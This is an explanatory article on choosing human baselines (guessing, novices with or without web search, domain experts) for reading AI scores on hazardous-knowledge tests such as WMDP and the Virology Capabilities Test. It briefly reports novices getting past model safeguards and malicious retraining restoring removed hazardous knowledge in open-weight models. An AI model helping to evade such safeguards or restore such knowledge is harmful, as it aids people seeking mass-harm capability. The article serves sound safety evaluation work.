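# Choosing human baselines for interpreting AI scores on hazardous-knowledge tests

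## What hazardous-knowledge tests measure and why a score needs a comparison

A hazardous-knowledge test is a set of questions, mostly from biology, chemistry and computer security, used as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone cause mass harm. The test is given to a language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and answers in text. Companies that build these models run the tests before release and publish the results in safety reports because they fear that a model could give a malicious amateur help that once required a specialist.

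The result is a percentage of correct answers, which means little by itself. Whether 60% is alarming depends on how people score on the same questions, and on whether those people are untrained, untrained but using a web browser, or scientists in the field. It also depends on the question format, which varies widely between tests.

### Quiz questions, troubleshooting and long tasks

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, has the simplest format. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, released 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each. *ICCU* (2026), a later paper that uses the test, counts 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions from accounts of the steps an attacker would have to take, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Random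 guessing scores 25% on average. A computer can mark the answers, so the test is easy to repeat on every new model, but it captures expertise less fully. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological safety tests of eight AI companies and thought many WMDP questions were closer to a science quiz than to real laboratory work.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is designed to test knowledge that textbooks omit. Its makers at SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, wanted problems like those a young researcher takes to a senior colleague, where an experiment has gone wrong and the test-taker must work out why or choose the next step. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists supplied more than 500 candidate questions, other experts reviewed them blind,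 and the team removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. The web-search filter affects any later comparison with people, since untrained people score low on VCT partly because the makers removed the questions they did well on.

VCT can run with free-text answers, but safety studies often use a select-all-that-apply version. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave models and experts a version with four to ten statements per question, in which the test-taker must mark every true statement and no false ones. This scoring rule, known as exact match, gives no credit for a nearly right answer. Random marking also scores very low, because a person who flips a coin for each of *n* statements has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of getting the question right,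 which is about 6% for four statements and 0.1% for ten.

Other tests use practical tasks instead of questions. Zhang and colleagues included three coding tasks of up to five hours each and a virology design problem of up to 13 hours, all done on a computer. In computer security, developers use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the competitor must break into a purpose-built system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A public collection called Cybench contains 40 of them. For its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta gave each model ten fifteen-minute tries at every challenge and counted a success if any try worked. A score of 25% under that rule does not mean the same thing as 25% on WMDP.

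### Why developers use proxies, and what a proxy leaves out

Publishing the most dangerous questions would give attackers hazardous knowledge, and US export-control law restricts some of the material. Li and colleagues therefore wrote questions about the prerequisites for that knowledge, closely related topics, or single components of it. SecureBio likewise left out a small part of virology that it judged too hazardous. It also cautions that VCT "does not measure hazardousness per se", since researchers use every technique in the test daily for beneficial work.

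While compiling WMDP, Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. They later tested Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on these questions. It scored about as well on them as on the public ones, both before and after the team trained it to forget hazardous material. This is decent evidence that the public questions resemble more dangerous ones. Both sets only test whether the model picks the right answer, though, so the result is not evidence that a good score goes with practical ability.

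Li and colleagues caution that a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Meta's figures for Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model for writing software, illustrate the gap between knowledge and ability. The model answered 63.6% of a set of WMDP cybersecurity questions correctly, but it fully broke into none of ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box, even though Meta had told it beforehand what kinds of weakness they had.

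Ho and Berg agree with sceptics of AI-assisted bioweapons that written biology tests barely measure two physical requirements: the manual skill that comes only from practice at the bench, and access to an equipped laboratory. They suspect, though, that the sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) addressed the gap in written tests with a randomised trial of 153 novices in a working laboratory.

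Because a proxy leaves out so much, a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that fails a fairly easy quiz on a subject probably lacks the knowledge to help anyone with it, whereas a model that passes may or may not be useful to an attacker. Still, a low score may not show low knowledge, because a model may refuse questions that it could answer. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, scored every refusal on their long virology task as zero. Weak prompting can also lower a score, which is why Meta tried several sets of instructions on Code World Model and reported the best result.

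### Baselines, uplift and models that anyone can download

A human baseline is the score of a defined group of people on the same questions the AI answered, under stated conditions such as the time allowed and whether they may search the web. It is easy to compare scores from different sets of questions by mistake. Meta tested its models on the 101 text-only VCT questions and compared their scores with an expert score of 22%, but that figure appears to be the average that SecureBio's virologists reached on selections from the whole set, including questions with images.

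A model's standalone score is the result it gets when it answers a test by itself. Uplift is how much better a person performs with a model than the same person would without it. Measuring uplift requires human participants, some with the model and some without, and costs far more than running a test. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports both standalone scores from automated tests and uplift from a separate study with nearly 800 participants. Neither measure can replace the other, because people do not always get all the help a model could provide. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices who were free to consult them.

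Here, a small model is a language model that can run on modest hardware. The term has no agreed size limit, and Meta calls Code World Model "relatively small" at 32 billion parameters, so a parameter count is more informative than the label. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A model that is both small and open-weight can run on a private machine, where no company sees the user's questions.

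The choice of comparison is pressing for open-weight models because their developers cannot add filters or monitoring to copies on other people's computers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for how developers report these tests, calls open-weight release decisions "often irreversible". A company that serves a model from its own computers, by contrast, can act on a worrying result whenever it turns up. Amazon's study found that Nova 2.0 Lite improved the scientific and technical side of planning a radiological attack, and the company responded with stronger filters and closer monitoring.

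The copies can also get better at the task after release, since their owners may add tools, find better prompts or retrain them. Meta left retraining by malicious users out of its assessment of Code World Model because it assumed that an attacker would not be an expert in language-model development. Li and colleagues propose removing hazardous knowledge from a model before release, but they acknowledge that their method does not stop someone from retraining an open model to restore it. A developer therefore has to make a single release decision using scores that may understate what the model will be able to do after others modify it. If the developer compares those scores with the wrong group of people, it cannot correct the mistake with a later release decision.

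### What a score of 60% could mean

McCaslin and colleagues describe a hypothetical multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which people with at most an undergraduate science education score 60%. The developer in the example states in advance that a model score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level ability, while a higher score would be only minor evidence for it. On VCT, by contrast, a score of 60% would be nearly three times the average of SecureBio's expert virologists and far above the 43.8% scored by OpenAI's o3, the best model in SecureBio's original comparison.

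Guessing also raises scores by different amounts on different tests. Suppose a test-taker knows a fraction *k* of the answers on WMDP and guesses blindly at the rest. The expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 60% corresponds to a *k* of about 47%. Real test-takers can often rule out an option or two, which would make the fraction they know even lower. On a select-all test graded by exact match, blind guessing adds almost nothing to the score.

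Meta's results for Code World Model show how far one model's scores can spread:

| Test | Questions | Score from random answers | Code World Model (32 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | 25% | 78.1% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 408 | 25% | 64.6% |
| VCT, text only | 101 | about 6% or less | 23.8% |

The lowest score in the table, on VCT, is the one that puts the model level with experts, who average about 22% on that test. Without that comparison, the model would seem good at biology in general and poor at virology. Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite shows the same pattern, with 82% on the WMDP biology questions and 29% on VCT.

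Some of the drop probably comes from the format rather than the subject. Meta also has a private set of questions about laboratory work with biological agents, 200 with a single right answer and 100 with several. Code World Model scored 69.5% on the single-answer questions and 28.7% on the others. The two groups of questions are not identical, so the comparison is rough, but a 41-point drop within the same body of material is a reason not to apply a threshold from one test to another.

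### Which people to compare with

Three groups of people supply most human baselines. A novice has little or no training or practical experience in the test's field. An internet-only novice is a novice who may search the web but not use a language model. A domain expert has advanced training or professional experience in the question's field.

A hypothetical example shows how the conclusion depends on the baseline. A small open-weight model scores 60% on a four-option test. Novices working from memory score 35%, internet-only novices 62% and domain experts 75%. The model outscores the novices working from memory, so it holds knowledge that most people have not memorized. It does not outscore the internet-only novices, so an untrained person could have found online whatever it can tell them about these questions. It scores below the experts, so on this evidence it could not replace a trained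 adviser. All three readings are correct, but a report that gave only the first would make the model sound far more dangerous than one that gave only the second.

The least demanding comparison is with what an untrained person already knows. It probably shouldn't influence a release decision much, since anyone able to download and run a model can presumably also use a search engine. A comparison with what that person could find out is closer to measuring what the model adds, but this is becoming harder to measure because search engines now mix AI-written answers into their results. Zhang and colleagues had to send their internet-only participants to a plain "Web" tab to keep Google's AI summaries out of the baseline.

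An expert baseline is relevant to a different fear, that a model could take the place of a scarce specialist whom an amateur would otherwise have to recruit or spend years becoming. Interpreting that baseline still requires knowing the test conditions. The experts whose scores Zhang and colleagues used had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except a language model or a colleague, so their baseline measures both what specialists know and what they can look up in that time.

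## Novices with and without internet search

A person who knows almost no biology will still answer some questions on a biology test correctly, through luck, clues in the wording, and a little half-remembered school science. The same person will probably do better with a web browser, but how much better depends heavily on the test. Random answers, unaided novices, and novices with only internet access are therefore three separate baselines.

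### Scores from random answers

Random answers earn an average of 25% on WMDP, and developers use this guessing score as a comparison. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model called Beam, gives scores between 58.6% and 78.2% for several models on WMDP's 408 chemistry questions and notes that every model exceeds 25%. Beating chance is easy. Random scores on 408 questions rarely differ from 25% by more than about four points, so even a model that scored 32% would be reliably better than chance.

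Reversing the earlier calculation, which assumed blind guesses at unknown answers, gives a rough correction for guessing on any test. If the score is *p* and blind guessing alone would score *c*, the fraction of answers known is (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). Beam scored 62.4% on the chemistry questions, so its corrected score is (0.624 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 50%. This is probably still too high, because the formula counts marks gained by ruling out one or two options as answers known outright.

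Under exact match, guessing by coin flip has a 1/2ⁿ chance of getting a question with *n* statements right, which is 6.25% for four statements and about 0.1% for ten. The guessing score for a test is the average of these chances over its questions. If the VCT had equal numbers of questions at each length from four to ten statements, its guessing score would be 1.8%.

A person who knew how the test was built could beat that figure. If a question has four statements and exactly two are true, there are six possible pairs, so someone who knew to pick two would guess right one time in six. The guessing score is therefore a floor for people who know nothing about the subject or the test.

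### Clues in the answer options

Question writers often give the answer away by accident. They qualify the correct option to make it strictly true, which makes it longer than the others. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of shortcuts in medical exam questions with images, lists this cue among several familiar ones. Words such as "always" and "never" tend to make wrong options implausible. An option may repeat a term from the question. Two options may differ by a single important word, which suggests that one of them is the answer.

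WMDP has this problem to a surprising degree. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), a study of removing hazardous knowledge from small models, reports that the longest option was correct in 42% of the biology questions and that options such as "All of the above" were correct most of the time. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), another team's study of models trained on data without hazardous biology, reports a 46% success rate for picking the longest option. The two teams may have measured length differently. At either rate, a person who knew no biology and always picked the longest option would score far above 25%, and the correction for guessing would wrongly attribute the difference to knowledge.

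*Deep Ignorance* also tested three models on the answer options alone, with the questions hidden. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 (32 billion parameters) 50.1%. Memorisation is unlikely to explain Llama 3.3's score, because its training data reportedly ends before WMDP was released. All three models chose correctly on 405 questions, or 31.8% of the set. If their correct answers had been independent, that overlap would have been only about 14%, so the models were probably responding to the same features of the options.

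Much smaller models can also pick the right answer from the options alone. The sparse-autoencoder study used 172 questions that Gemma 2B, a model with about two billion parameters, answered correctly in all 24 possible orderings of the options. With the question removed, the model still picked the right option in every ordering for 39 of them.

These clues can change a small model's score considerably. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained for *Deep Ignorance* scored 52.8% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, 73.3% on the 405 questions that the other models had answered from the options alone, and 43.2% on the remaining 868.

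Some of the difference reflects real knowledge. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the reasoning that models wrote while answering without the question. Some models relied on superficial features, but others recalled relevant facts, ruled out false options or worked out what the missing question must have been. *BenchMarker* (2026), which describes tools for finding flaws in tests, gives a harmless example in which the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A test-taker might pick the can because it is the only drink, which takes no knowledge. Another might notice that the other items are hard to dispose of, infer that the question is about recycling, and pick the can because they understand the subject. Removing all 405 questions therefore discards some real knowledge along with the clues, so 43.2% may underestimate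 what the 6.9-billion-parameter model knows.

All of these measurements come from models or simple rules, and people may be better or worse at using these clues. Still, choosing the longest option takes no training, so 25% is probably too low an estimate of an unaided novice's score on WMDP biology. A novice with decent exam technique could plausibly score above 40%. Clues help less under exact match, where a test-taker who uses a hint to judge one statement gets no credit without also judging the others correctly.

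A web browser would also raise the unaided score more on some tests than on others. Li and colleagues write that parts of WMDP biology consist mainly of knowledge that a low-skilled person can readily find in routine online sources, so an internet-only novice should do well on those questions. A browser should help much less on VCT, because SecureBio removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching.

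### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio or the data company Scale AI, directly measured internet-only novices and compared them with novices who could consult language models. They counted people as novices if they reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments.

Ten participants from outside science and engineering took the written and multiple-choice tests over two months. Most had studied subjects such as English, film, communications or psychology, though two had studied computing. They alternated between the internet-only and assisted conditions from one task to the next, which reduces the risk that the more capable people were concentrated in one condition. Another 47 participants, with science or engineering backgrounds and Python programming experience, did the long coding and design tasks. Each worked in only one condition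 and typically completed one task.

| Test | Subject | Tasks | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Practical work with human pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | Basic laboratory techniques | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Practical research skills | 28 | 1.5 hours |
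| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| World Class Biology | Research problems in several parts | 20 | 6 hours |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Biology coding tasks | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | A multi-part design problem | 1 | 13 hours |

Internet-only participants could use any source except a language model or an AI search summary. Assisted participants could switch between several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could also request one report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. Everyone submitted a best guess and a confidence rating every 30 minutes. They stopped when time ran out or when they had made no real progress since the last check.

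On VCT, internet-only novices scored 5.1% and assisted novices 27.7%. On HPCT, the scores were 10.4% and 41.3%. The widest gap was on one of the three coding tasks, where internet-only novices averaged 16.7% and assisted novices 77.8%. Both groups scored zero on another coding task. Internet-only scores changed little during a session, while assisted scores rose on most tests.

Long-Form Virology was the exception. Internet-only participants averaged 58.2% and assisted participants 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The team suspects that giving every participant the key scientific paper removed most of the models' advantage, because participants had to read the right source but not find it. If so, a good part of the models' benefit elsewhere may have come from helping participants find and choose information. However, one task is weak evidence for that, and the team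 had also left a required section out of the instructions.

Zhang and colleagues summarise their results by saying that assisted novices were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This number is an odds ratio, which is easy to misread as a ratio of accuracies. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives about 0.22, which corresponds to 18% accuracy. They estimate that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, so assisted novices gave roughly three and a half times as many correct answers but still got more than four in five wrong. The misreading would be worse on an easier test, because the same odds ratio would raise novices who started at 50% to 81%, well short of doubling their score.

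On some tests the models scored much higher alone than novices did using them. Standalone models scored 49.2% on MBCT, against 25.3% for assisted novices, and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, against 42.2%. On HPCT, assisted novices scored a fraction of a point above the standalone average of 41.1%. They also beat the standalone average on Long-Form Virology, though two of the four models had refused most or all of the prompts there. On Humanity's Last Exam they scored 27.8%, above even the best single model's 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that going back and forth with a model helps on more open-ended questions. But the score may instead reflect the fact that a few participants found some of the exam's questions posted online, which led the team to end that part of the study early.

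*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts the best standalone score on the select-all version of VCT at about 52% by April 2026, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The assisted scores still come from 2025 models, and updating them would require recruiting people again.

The study's finding on safeguards needs more caution than its standalone scores. In Scale AI's own summary, Scale Labs says that nearly 90% of participants met no meaningful barrier to hazardous information. Zhang and colleagues obtained the figure by having language models label participants' notes, and 89.6% of assisted participants gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards. This is weaker evidence than if those participants had reported having no difficulty. The labels also look noisy, because the labelling models recorded refusals by an AI model for 22.1% of the internet-only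 group, which had no AI model to use.

The novice baseline has other weaknesses. Ten people produced all the scores on the written and multiple-choice tests, so one unusually diligent or careless participant could shift an average. The team could not rule out secret use of outside models, though it argues that most of these participants had little reason to cheat because they worked on site for hourly pay with no bonus for good answers. Being paid this way also gave them little reason to persevere with hard questions. McCaslin and colleagues warn that poorly motivated participants can make the baseline artificially low, so that a model looks more dangerous than it is. Participants also knew which condition they were in, and those without models may have tried less hard because they expected to fail.

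### Whether 5.1% is better than guessing

Two participants attempted each of the 60 VCT questions. If one worked in each condition, the internet-only group got about three of 60 answers right, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 14%. If each condition had two participants per question, the group got about six of 120 right, with an interval of about 2% to 11%. The guessing score of 1.8%, which assumes an even mix of question lengths, falls inside the wider interval and at the edge of the narrower one. If most of the questions were short, the guessing score could be as high as 6.25%, above the novices' score of about 5%. Both intervals are too narrow because they treat the answers as independent, although only ten people gave them.

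The data therefore do not establish that internet-only novices scored better than random guessing on VCT. The HPCT score of 10.4% is stronger evidence of some knowledge, because it exceeds even the 6.25% that coin flips would earn if every question had only four statements. With 40 questions, though, luck could explain a gap of that size.

Novices who score near the guessing level under exact match may still have learned something from their searches. A person who judges single statements correctly 65% of the time is clearly doing better than a coin flip, but has only about a 5% chance (0.65⁷) of getting all the statements right in a seven-statement question. At 83% accuracy per statement, the chance rises to about 27%. Under these assumptions, an improvement of 18 percentage points on single statements could produce the entire gap between internet-only and assisted novices on VCT. The numbers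 are only illustrative, because judgements about statements in the same question are not really independent, but they show how exact match can make a moderate difference in knowledge look enormous.

Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by also counting the changes needed to turn each answer into the correct one. Assisted novices' answers needed fewer changes at every check during the task. The advantage is therefore real, although a ratio of exact-match scores exaggerates its size.

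The study had no group of novices working from memory, so its results don't show how much of a score came from internet search rather than prior knowledge. This matters little on VCT, because the internet-only score is so close to the floor, but it would matter much more on an easier test such as WMDP.

### Who counts as a novice

Whether someone is a novice depends on the test. A programmer with no biology background is a novice on VCT but may be close to an expert on the cybersecurity questions in WMDP. Novices are harder to identify when tasks require skills from more than one field. The 47 participants who did the coding and design work were new to the biology but had programming skills that many of the tasks required, so their scores are weak evidence of what a person with neither skill could do.

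Biology undergraduates are a more awkward case, because AI companies' policies seem to be about people like them. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", OpenAI to "novice" actors, and Google DeepMind to actors with low to medium resources. Anterola and colleagues match all three to their lowest category of attacker, a novice with basic scientific training, and place people with master's-level knowledge in the next category up. Most of the ten people behind the 5.1% score had less scientific training than that lowest category. Biology undergraduates would probably have scored higher, which would have made the models' apparent contribution smaller. Future studies may move in that direction anyway, since *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) predicts that most of them will recruit college students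 who are already motivated and familiar with AI.

People with the same knowledge of biology can also differ greatly in how well they search. A librarian or an investigative journalist may find in ten minutes what another novice misses in an hour. One internet-only participant in Zhang and colleagues' study described having no background and just diving into papers, whereas someone trained to search scientific literature would have started differently. Some participants had also tested or prompted language models before, which helps only in the assisted condition and may have widened the gap.

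The definition of a novice is hardest to apply to someone with months to spare. One internet-only participant watched an entire video course during a coding task to understand a standard method for searching genetic sequences. Over months, the same person could work through textbooks and university lectures, and at some point would stop being a novice. Internet-only scores hardly rose over a 90-minute session, but that is not good evidence about the effect of longer study, because exact-match scoring may give no credit until the learner understands enough to judge every statement in a question.

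No single definition of "novice" settles all of these cases, so describing the group is safer than relying on the word. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends replacing the phrase "human uplift study" with a description of the AI system, the outcome, the population and the alternative. Described this way, the VCT result is narrower than a finding about novices in general. It is the effect of access to several leading models of 2025 on exact-match accuracy, for ten people with little or no biology, compared with web search for up to 90 minutes.

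### Internet search as the alternative to a model

Internet search is a useful comparison because attackers already have it, so a model that repeats information from a web page changes little. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) makes this comparison the central test for claims about open-weight models. It criticises an earlier paper by Gopal and colleagues on pandemic-causing pathogens for not comparing the model with information widely available online. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with help from the internet, from GPT-4o, or from a research version of the model that did not refuse dangerous requests.

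Including an internet-only group can reverse a conclusion. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2024 exercise by Mouton and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, in which teams planned biological attacks with or without a language model. Access to a model produced no statistically significant improvement in the plans' viability over the internet alone. Without the internet-only teams, readers might have credited the model with everything the assisted teams produced. The web also offers things that a text-based model lacks. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no significant benefit from model access on its main measure, participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

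A first objection is that few people now search the internet without AI, because AI-written answers are part of ordinary search. OpenAI's policy compares a model against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. A fixed date lets developers compare models from different years against the same standard, but the comparison measures how much AI has added since that date. Someone deciding whether to release one more model may care more about what it adds to the AI tools that people already use.

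Tests may also overstate how well novices would do with internet search in practice. A test gives the novice a well-formed question, and often the possible answers as well. A person working alone would first have to notice that something had gone wrong and find the right search terms. A language model can respond to a vague description and ask for details, while a search engine depends mostly on the user's wording. The gap between searching and using a model may therefore be wider in practice than on a test. Web searches can also leave records with a search company, whereas private use of a small open-weight model need not.

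In other ways the comparison is too easy on the model. A determined person without AI could do much more than search for ninety minutes, including taking courses, reading textbooks and asking an expert. When a test's developers remove the questions that a search can answer, as SecureBio did for VCT, novices with only the internet score very low. A model that scores 10% on VCT therefore doubles the novices' score even though it gets 90% of the questions wrong.

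For release decisions, novices with internet search are still a better starting baseline than novices without it. But a model's lead over internet-only novices is only evidence that it contains more knowledge than those particular people could find in the time they had. To show that the model gives a determined amateur something otherwise out of reach, evaluators would need a comparison group with weeks or months to learn, and Zhang and colleagues' longest task lasted 13 hours.

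## Domain experts as the baseline

Who counts as a domain expert depends heavily on how broadly evaluators define the field. A plant geneticist with a doctorate is an expert in biology, but may know little more than a good undergraduate about growing viruses in animal cells. Whether a model has beaten "the experts" on a virology test therefore depends partly on whether the evaluators count such geneticists as experts.

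### Four meanings of "expert"

The loosest standard is a doctorate in the broad field. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, studied what OpenAI's open-weight models could do after malicious retraining. Their experts had a doctorate in a relevant branch of biology and at least a year of laboratory work. Many people who meet that standard will never have worked on the subject of a given question.

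SecureBio also asks that experts specialize in the question's subfield. It gave its virologists VCT questions from their own areas. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the same matching for the related tests on human pathogens (HPCT) and molecular biology (MBCT). Even a well-matched specialist may never have done the experiment in the question.

A practitioner who has carried out the procedure is an expert in an even stronger sense. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test called TroubleshootingBench. Scientists wrote out procedures they had personally used in the laboratory, then wrote questions in which someone had made a mistake and the experiment had failed. Twelve other scientists with doctorates, who mostly lacked the question writers' experience with these procedures, took the test. The human scores therefore measure how well scientists diagnose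 faults in other people's procedures.

The last group is specialists in weapons or biodefence. Companies mostly employ them to write questions and mark answers. OpenAI, for example, designed a set of long-answer questions with Gryphon Scientific because the firm had experience with dangerous agents in national-security work. Wallace and colleagues give an "approximate" expert score of 20% on those questions but do not say who the experts were. None of the better-documented expert scores comes from weapons specialists, so a model that "outperforms experts" by those scores has outperformed ordinary scientists.

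### Expert scores and the conditions behind them

Zhang and colleagues report expert scores of 22.2% on VCT, 31.0% on HPCT and 32.5% on MBCT, all graded by exact match. The experts had not seen the questions before. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

Other reports give nearly the same figures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses 33% for MBCT. SecureBio says this score exceeds the experts' median, so the median is slightly lower. The Beam report also gives an expert score of 21.1% for the text-only questions in a revised version of VCT. That is close to the experts' score for the whole test, so including image questions in the expert average probably had little effect on Meta's comparison with text-only model scores.

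Novices with language models outscored the experts by 5.5 points on VCT and by about 10 on HPCT, and scored about 7 points lower on MBCT. But the novices had up to 90 minutes per question, three to six times as long as the experts. With another hour, the experts might have closed the gap on VCT.

The expert score usually quoted for WMDP biology is much higher, at 60.5%. It reportedly comes from only two experts, who had up to a week but no outside resources. Their score is nearly three times that of SecureBio's virologists, probably mostly because the tests differ. Correcting for guessing on a four-option test lowers 60.5% to about 47%, and clues in the answer options may have inflated even that. The long deadline probably helped little, since the experts could not look anything up.

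The WMDP score therefore measures what two people remembered, while the VCT score measures what specialists could work out in half an hour with a web browser. A model tested without tools can't look anything up either, so the WMDP comparison is fairer in that respect, although two people are too few to represent a profession.

OpenAI has published expert scores for several tests of laboratory troubleshooting. For one of them, it took 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, a test by the research organisation FutureHouse, and removed the answer options. Each question describes a common published procedure containing a serious error and the result of following it, and the test-taker must write how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience answered. According to OpenAI, their median score was 42% and their consensus score was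 54%. The consensus score is the share of questions for which the experts' most common answer was correct.

| Test | Format | Expert score | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Select all that apply | 22.1% to 22.2% | Mean, in most accounts |
| HPCT | Select all that apply | 31% | Median |
| MBCT | Select all that apply | 32.5% to 33% | Median |
| World-Class Biology | Written answers | 14% | Mean |
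| WMDP biology | One answer from four | 60.5% | Score from two experts |
| ProtocolQA, OpenAI's version | Short written answers | 42% | Median |
| ProtocolQA, OpenAI's version | Short written answers | 54% | Consensus |
| OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test | Multiple choice | 63% | 80th percentile |
| OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test | Multiple choice | 80% | Consensus |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short written answers | 36.4% | 80th percentile |

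### Why experts get questions in their own field wrong

Exact-match scoring explains much of why virologists got almost four in five virology questions wrong, even with internet access. On a question with seven statements, a person who judges each one correctly 81% of the time has about a 23% chance of getting all seven right (0.81⁷ ≈ 0.23). The virologists may therefore have judged roughly four in five statements correctly, which is a better measure of what they knew than the headline score.

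The same arithmetic shrinks a model's lead over experts. Beam, a large open-weight model from Reflection, scored 52% on the text-only VCT questions, while experts scored 21.1%. On seven-statement questions, those scores correspond to about 91% and 80% accuracy per statement. Beam would still be clearly ahead, but by 11 points instead of 31.

An expert's score also depends on narrow experience, because laboratory science consists of many procedures and two virologists may share few of them. The questions in OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test are meant to be obscure to outsiders, and some have answers that a person could get only by tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. A low score on such a question is weak evidence about an expert's general competence. The evaluators also selected many of these questions for difficulty, which lowers everyone's score.

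Some of the official answers may also be wrong or open to dispute. If the answer key for a select-all test were wrong about just 2% of statements, about 13% of seven-statement questions would contain at least one error, and a perfect expert could score no higher than about 87%. Errors at that rate would explain little of the low VCT score, because removing the faulty questions would raise the virologists' score from 22% to only about 25%.

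Disputed answers could be a bigger problem for ProtocolQA, because a failed experiment can often be fixed in more than one way. If 54% is a consensus score, the most common answer among scientists with doctorates was marked wrong on nearly half the questions. Either most of them missed the same errors in the protocols, or the marking rejected some reasonable fixes. A language model did the marking and may also have made mistakes.

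Evaluators could look for errors in the answer key by checking whether the experts' wrong answers agree. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar check on questions that Reflection used for training. A model attempted each question several times, and if several attempts gave the same answer but the official answer was different, the company took this as a sign that the official answer was wrong. The same "wrong" answer from several experts working independently deserves at least as much attention. If the experts give many different wrong answers, they probably just found the question hard.

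### Mean, median, best individual or consensus

One set of expert answers can produce very different baselines. Suppose five experts score 10%, 12%, 15%, 20% and 53%. The baseline could be their median (15%), their mean (22%) or the best individual score (53%). If a model scored 18%, its developer could truthfully report that it beat the median expert, that it scored below the expert mean, or that it scored far below the best expert.

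Real groups of experts can be this uneven. Zhang and colleagues note that the leading model in SecureBio's original VCT study outscored 94% of the virologists, even within their own specialisms. The other 6% did at least as well as that model, OpenAI's o3, so it would not have met a standard of beating the best individual. That standard also depends on how many experts take part, since the best of forty will usually outscore the best of ten.

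A group's consensus is usually more accurate than a typical member because people who are wrong tend to choose different wrong answers, which splits their votes. If five experts each have a 60% chance of being right and their errors are independent, a majority will be right 68% of the time. With 19 experts, this rises to 81%. Real groups gain less from voting because experts trained in the same way often make the same mistakes.

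OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test shows how much this choice can matter. In its 2025 model card, OpenAI compared several models with both the 80th-percentile expert, at 63%, and the expert consensus, at 80%. Every model scored between the two, so each outscored at least four in five individual experts but fell short of the experts as a group. In its system card for GPT-5.5 (2026), OpenAI mentions only the consensus, and reports that GPT-5.5 falls below the expert baseline while a stronger version, GPT-5.5 Pro, passes it with 81.67%. Someone who read only the later card would think that OpenAI's models had only just caught up with experts on this test.

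Sources even disagree about what the expert scores represent. OpenAI calls the 54% on ProtocolQA a consensus, but Wallace and colleagues, also at OpenAI and writing in the same month, call it the 80th-percentile expert's score. With 19 experts, the 80th percentile would be about the fourth- or fifth-best individual score. Krishna and colleagues describe the 22.1% on VCT as an average, while OpenAI calls it a median.

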